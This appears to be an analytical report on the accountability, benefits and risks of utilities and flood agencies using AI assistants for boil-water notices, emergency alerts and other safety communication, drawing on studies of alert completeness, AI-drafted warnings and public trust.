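The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of machines that learn. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control, but neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict its behavior. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

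The main reply is that an organization doesn't need to predict each answer to be responsible for using the system. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, compare assistants with human staff. A company answers for what its writers and sales agents tell people, and it should still be responsible if it replaces them with software. Otherwise companies would have a reason to use AI because other people would bear the consequences of its mistakes. They accept that this rule would make some AI services unprofitable.

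The reply is persuasive for a utility's own assistant. The utility's managers can learn from tests that some residents will get wrong answers, even if they can't know which ones, much as a bottling company knows that a few bottles will burst. They also choose whether the assistant answers safety questions. Matthias's argument is stronger on blame. If a feed fails in a way that no careful engineer would have foreseen, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but the utility can still explain the failure, fix it and pay the resident's medical bills.

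In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when automated systems fail, blame often falls on the nearest human, who had little control. A crumple zone is the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

In the evacuation example, the planner who copied 17.2 made a mistake and is the obvious person to blame, but the county may have provided the tool, offered no training and allowed briefings without sources. An employee who approves hundreds of drafts a day is just as easy to blame. By contrast, under the Hamm court's order, the managing directors face up to six months' detention if the company breaks the ban and fails to pay the fine.

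### Which remedies would help?

A named owner is a senior manager who has to explain serious errors and can switch the assistant off. The role is useful only if it comes with authority and a budget. A junior web editor with the title "AI lead" would be blamed for errors without having the power to fix them.

Chat logs would help the resident more than any other measure, provided they still exist when she complains. English law generally allows three years to bring an injury claim, so a utility that deletes its chats after 30 days could destroy the evidence before she has spoken to a lawyer. Keeping every chat for years would be a privacy risk, so a reasonable compromise is to preserve the chats from an affected area whenever a notice is issued and delete the rest sooner. The assistant could also email each user a copy of their chat with a reference number.

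For officials, the equivalent is a rule that every figure in a decision paper needs an original source and a time, and that a chatbot doesn't count as a source. Under that rule, the planner would have had no source to cite for the 17.2 figure, and someone might have looked up the forecast.

Contracts determine which company ultimately bears the cost, but they can't take away an injured resident's rights against the utility. Reed Smith advises companies to settle who reimburses whom, who is responsible for safety updates, and who must hand over information needed in a lawsuit. A cap on the vendor's liability can leave the utility with most of the cost. For example, if a vendor charges $30,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees, and 100 households each recover $2,000, the utility pays $170,000 of the $200,000 total.

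Corrections have to be quick. When the Munich publishers' lawyer emailed Google on February 2, Google replied the same day that it couldn't process the complaint and pointed to an online form. The publishers used the form, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar summary, according to PPC Land. Many boil-water notices end in less than those eight days. When another company's assistant gives the wrong answer, a utility can only complain and publish a correction.

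Utilities already have to report serious water-quality events, but they don't necessarily have to report a wrong answer about one. With a shared register of errors and near misses, they could warn other utilities that use the same vendor. The register would work only if employees could report their own mistakes without becoming the scapegoat that Elish describes.

A complaints route matters most for losses too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Moffatt represented himself and paid C$125 in fees, which the tribunal ordered Air Canada to refund, but the order came 15 months after he bought the first ticket. A utility could resolve complaints faster, for example by making a fixed payment for documented costs whenever it can confirm a false all-clear from its log. An ombudsman can also recommend an apology or a payment without finding that anyone broke the law, which may be the landscaping firm's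 best chance of getting any money back.

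## Should utilities and flood agencies offer such assistants?

Utilities and flood agencies should compare any assistant with the information people get now, which is often poor. Many web pages about contaminated water leave out what a household can do about it, and most emergency alerts that local officials sent to US phones over a decade lacked basic facts. But a better web page or a fill-in template might fill some of these gaps as well as an assistant would, with less risk.

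### What people find online now

In *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging*, Hutchins, van Swol and colleagues (2026) examined the top 98 websites in Google results for "PFAS" and "water". They assessed how serious and how personal each site made the risk sound, and whether it told readers what to do. They worked from a theory that people may feel hopeless and stop paying attention if they read about a danger without a remedy, but have no reason to act if they see no serious danger.

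Most sites conveyed the risk poorly or gave too little practical advice. News sites conveyed the danger, often in anxious language, but gave little practical advice, though somewhat more than government sites. Local government and utility sites tended to play down the personal risk, even in areas with higher PFAS levels. Readers often had to open another page or search a long report to learn how to test their water or which filter to buy. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New Study Reveals Online PFAS Information from Public Sources Can Fall Short* (2026) describes a local government site that sent readers from report to report, making it hard to find data showing contamination above safe levels. Yet people want to know about filters, according to Wisconsin Sea Grant's *New study shows Americans searching for ways to reduce PFAS exposure*.

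An assistant could give the filter advice in its first reply, but only if someone has written that advice down. If it retrieves text only from the utility's site, it will omit whatever the site omits, and an accurate summary of a page that plays down the risk will play it down too. Hutchins and colleagues recommend putting clear advice, such as "use a pitcher filter", on the main page. A utility should do that before it buys a chatbot, because the change also helps people who don't use the chatbot. The study analyzed the websites' wording. It didn't measure what readers did next or compare the websites with an assistant.

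No one seems to have published a comparison of a water assistant with a utility's phone line on waiting times or correct answers. The obvious advantage of an assistant is access at night, though some utilities' assistants, such as American Water's, are available only during office hours.

### Alerts written by people

In the United States, public officials can send Wireless Emergency Alerts to every compatible phone in an area. A good alert names its source, the hazard, the location and the time, and tells people how to protect themselves. For *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) checked 6,080 alerts from 2012 to 2022 and found all five elements in only 8.5%. Olson gives the breakdown in a presentation of the same title.

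| Element | 90-character alerts | 360-character alerts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.2% | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Hazard | 70.3% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| What to do | 64.0% | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| Time | 32.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Source | 26.6% | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| All five | 2.9% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

Length explains part of the problem, but nearly four-fifths of the longer alerts were also incomplete. The count excluded National Weather Service alerts, so it doesn't apply to that agency's flash flood warnings.

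In her testimony to Congress, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton (2025) blames poor alerts on weak training and testing requirements. Only one person in each organization has to take a two-hour online course, and a monthly test message can consist of the word "Test" three times. Jargon also confuses people. In one study she cites, many couldn't tell whether "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant prepare to leave or leave now. According to *Are we safe yet?*, officials also rarely send a message when the danger has passed, so an assistant will usually have no all-clear to find.

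Better alerts don't require an LLM. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested alerts built from a standard list of contents. People understood and believed these alerts more than alerts in the current style, and felt more able to act, even when the current-style alert was complete. All 973 participants came from New York City, according to slides published by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2025), and none of the five hazards was a flood. The same researchers built a dashboard that uses tested content to produce alerts for more than 50 kinds of hazard (Nolan, 2025, *UAlbany Researchers Develop FEMA Dashboard to Support Emergency Alert Messaging*). The dashboard's second version added all-clear messages.

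### Alerts drafted by AI

*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write more than 100,000 warnings about past disasters and attacks. The model followed FEMA's safety advice and expert guidance on tone. Two specialists in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the warnings, found wrong advice in five and made minor edits to 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". At that rate, a county that sent 20 unchecked alerts a year would send one with wrong advice about every ten years.

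That is an impressive result for a weak model, but the model was given an organized list of events, which emergency managers tend not to have in the middle of the night. If nobody tells a model when a river will crest, it may invent a time when asked for a complete alert, and the alert would then pass a check for all five elements. Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings* describes a consultancy's trial that included prompts to check for incomplete information. Templates also make missing information easy to see, because they show an empty field. A fair test would compare AI drafting with the dashboard rather than with the 8.5%, but Sutton and colleagues didn't include AI drafts in their experiment.

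Quality can also vary between languages without showing up in automatic scores. Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, trained a small Llama model to write warnings directly in five languages, rather than translate finished ones. One native speaker per language chose the best of three drafts for each of 50 events. When the prompt included safety guidelines, the Bulgarian speaker rejected all three drafts for 13 events. Without the guidelines, the speaker could always choose a draft. The automatic scores for the two versions were close, so developers who relied on them would have missed the problem. A current model would probably write better Bulgarian, but an agency would still need a Bulgarian speaker to check.

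Utilities and flood agencies have to check alerts before sending them. At Citizen, an app that sends crime alerts, AI sent the first notice and staff added context or removed private details afterward, according to a source cited in 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*.

### Do people trust the result?

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and agreement between the two raised trust further. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious one. If that holds elsewhere, an assistant's false reassurance will do the most damage among people who haven't received the official warning.

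A University of Texas team ran emergency messages as Facebook advertisements in February 2025 and found that AI-written ones often seem more credible than human-written ones. The AI-written messages also caused more concern, while the human-written ones made people feel safer, according to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025). These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of the Chinese experiments, because the Texas team compared styles of writing, while the Chinese experiments compared named sources.

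In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, labeling a public health message as AI-written made it less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. People who learned only afterward that AI had written the message trusted the source much less. EU law may let an agency omit the label from a notice that staff have reviewed, but the agency would risk its reputation if people later found out that AI wrote it.

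### Four positions

Few utilities or agencies have published a reasoned policy, so their practice is the best guide to what they think.

One view is that utilities and flood agencies should not offer generated answers on safety matters. The cybersecurity agencies that advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions in industrial plants come close to this view. Most emergency managers are cautious too, according to *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which drew on workshops with them. The best arguments for this view are that a utility issues too few notices to show from them that serious errors are rare, and that a wrong answer under its name carries official weight.

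One objection to a ban is that residents can ask ChatGPT instead. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. On topics such as health and public services, 63% to 70% trusted chatbots' accuracy at least somewhat, though on most topics they trusted experts and web search more. The participants came from an online panel and had good digital skills, so the figures may overstate trust in the country as a whole. Supporters of a ban can reply that residents would still be referred to the official notice.

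How well that reply works depends on what people do next. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 residents under a boil-water notice ask their utility's assistant about it, and it refers them all to the notice. If 700 read it and 300 ask a general-purpose assistant that falsely reassures 10% of them, 30 people are misled. If the utility's assistant answered all 1,000 itself, it would mislead fewer people only if its error rate were below 3%. At 0.5%, it would mislead five. But the utility would be accountable for those five and probably not for the 30, which gives it a reason to refuse even when answering would protect more people.

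Agencies could offer an assistant that generates answers only from verified data. Fadurudeen built Stormwise this way, and in his replay, access to real alerts removed false reassurance. Official data is sometimes late, as it was in Atlanta in May 2026, when the advisory lagged behind the loss of pressure. However, a late notice misleads website readers just as badly, and staff can switch off the assistant's safety answers as soon as they suspect a problem.

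This camp and the first could agree on how to answer "Is there a notice on my street?", because code can look up the record and display approved text without a model generating anything. They would disagree about follow-up questions, such as whether a dishwasher makes plates safe. The first camp would hand the question to a person whenever no approved answer exists, and it is better for an assistant to say it doesn't know than to give a fluent guess.

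**Utilities and flood agencies could offer assistants to staff but not to the public.** Staff know the network and can check an answer against the source. Covington Water District has started with its employees, and Texas A&M researchers designed a system that sorts disaster reports for emergency professionals (Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026)). Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, favor having emergency managers draft warnings with AI, and say managers grow more willing to use it with practice.

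If only staff can use the assistant, one official's mistake can still reach a whole county, as the Alabama hurricane graphic did, and a resident with a question at midnight is no better informed. The argument for this restriction is that a colleague can independently check a single draft alert, but nobody can check thousands of separate chats that way.

Utilities and flood agencies could publish machine-readable official data before offering their own assistants. The trade body NAWC's training in writing web pages for chatbots is a step in this direction. A utility could go further by publishing each notice with separate fields for its status, area and times. The argument for doing so is that people who have never heard of a utility's chatbot will ask their questions elsewhere, however good that chatbot is.

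Publishing the data doesn't ensure that other organizations' assistants will use it, and a search assistant may not open the page. But the same record can supply the utility's map, its recorded phone message and any assistant it builds later. Publishing the data is the only one of the four policies that makes each of the others safer.

### Four questions put to the test

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | How fast the facts change | Better source within reach |
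|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my bill $40 higher? | Low, and the utility can refund it | Monthly | The account record, or staff in office hours |
| My tap test shows 12 µg/L of lead. What should I do? | High but slow to appear | Rules change over years | Utility or health staff, but often not the website |
| How full is the reservoir? | Usually low for a household | Daily | The published level |
| Is the flash flood warning for my street? | Possibly fatal within the hour | Within minutes | The official warning |

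An assistant for billing questions is easy to justify. With access to the account, it can explain how a leak or a new rate affected the bill, and the customer can dispute the answer later. Restricting the assistant to staff would give up this benefit for little gain in safety.

A public assistant could improve most on what people have now by answering the question about lead in drinking water. The facts change slowly enough for experts to approve an answer in advance, covering filters, cold water and the service line. Judging by the PFAS study, many websites probably make such advice hard to find. A general ban on safety answers would be a mistake here if it also ruled out approved text. Questions about a particular child's exposure should go to a person instead of getting a generated answer.

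Ordinary code can answer a question about the reservoir's level by inserting today's volume, the share of capacity and the seasonal average into a fixed sentence. A utility that publishes those three figures with a date may not need its own assistant. A wrong answer is riskier when an official asks, because a watering ban could depend on it.

A chatbot can't wake anyone at night, so it can't replace a phone alert or a siren. It may help someone already awake check whether their address is inside the warning area. Code should match the location and show the official warning word for word, and the assistant should never tell anyone it is safe to stay. An agency that can't keep a live feed of warnings running shouldn't offer the service, and would do better to spend the money on complete alerts.

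Chatbots can help people from different racial groups prepare for hurricanes, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Can Help Diverse Communities Prepare for Florida Hurricanes*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. A flood agency could reasonably offer an assistant that explains sandbags and insurance before a warning is issued and shows only official text while one is in force.

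### Utilities without a review team

If a small utility gets ten questions a day, someone could read every answer in 20 minutes. The bigger difficulty is that the person qualified to do so may also be the one repairing a burst water main when the number of questions suddenly rises.

Such a utility can limit its assistant to bills and office hours and send every safety question to one notice page. That page needs a status, an area, a start time and instructions, and a county dispatcher could update it from a phone call while the operator works. Ready-made text would help. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Nardi, 2026) announces PFAS resources for Wisconsin communities, but national help has been slow. GAO recommended that EPA set a time frame for more resources on explaining PFAS risks to customers and publish a compliance guide for small systems. The recommendation on the guide was still open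 in February 2026.

Several small utilities could also share an assistant run by a state agency or a regional association. The agency or association could afford on-call reviewers and would collect test cases from many notices instead of a few. But one software fault could then misinform every member's customers at once, so each utility would still need its own switch to turn off safety answers. A small utility is better off without a vendor's product that lacks this switch.
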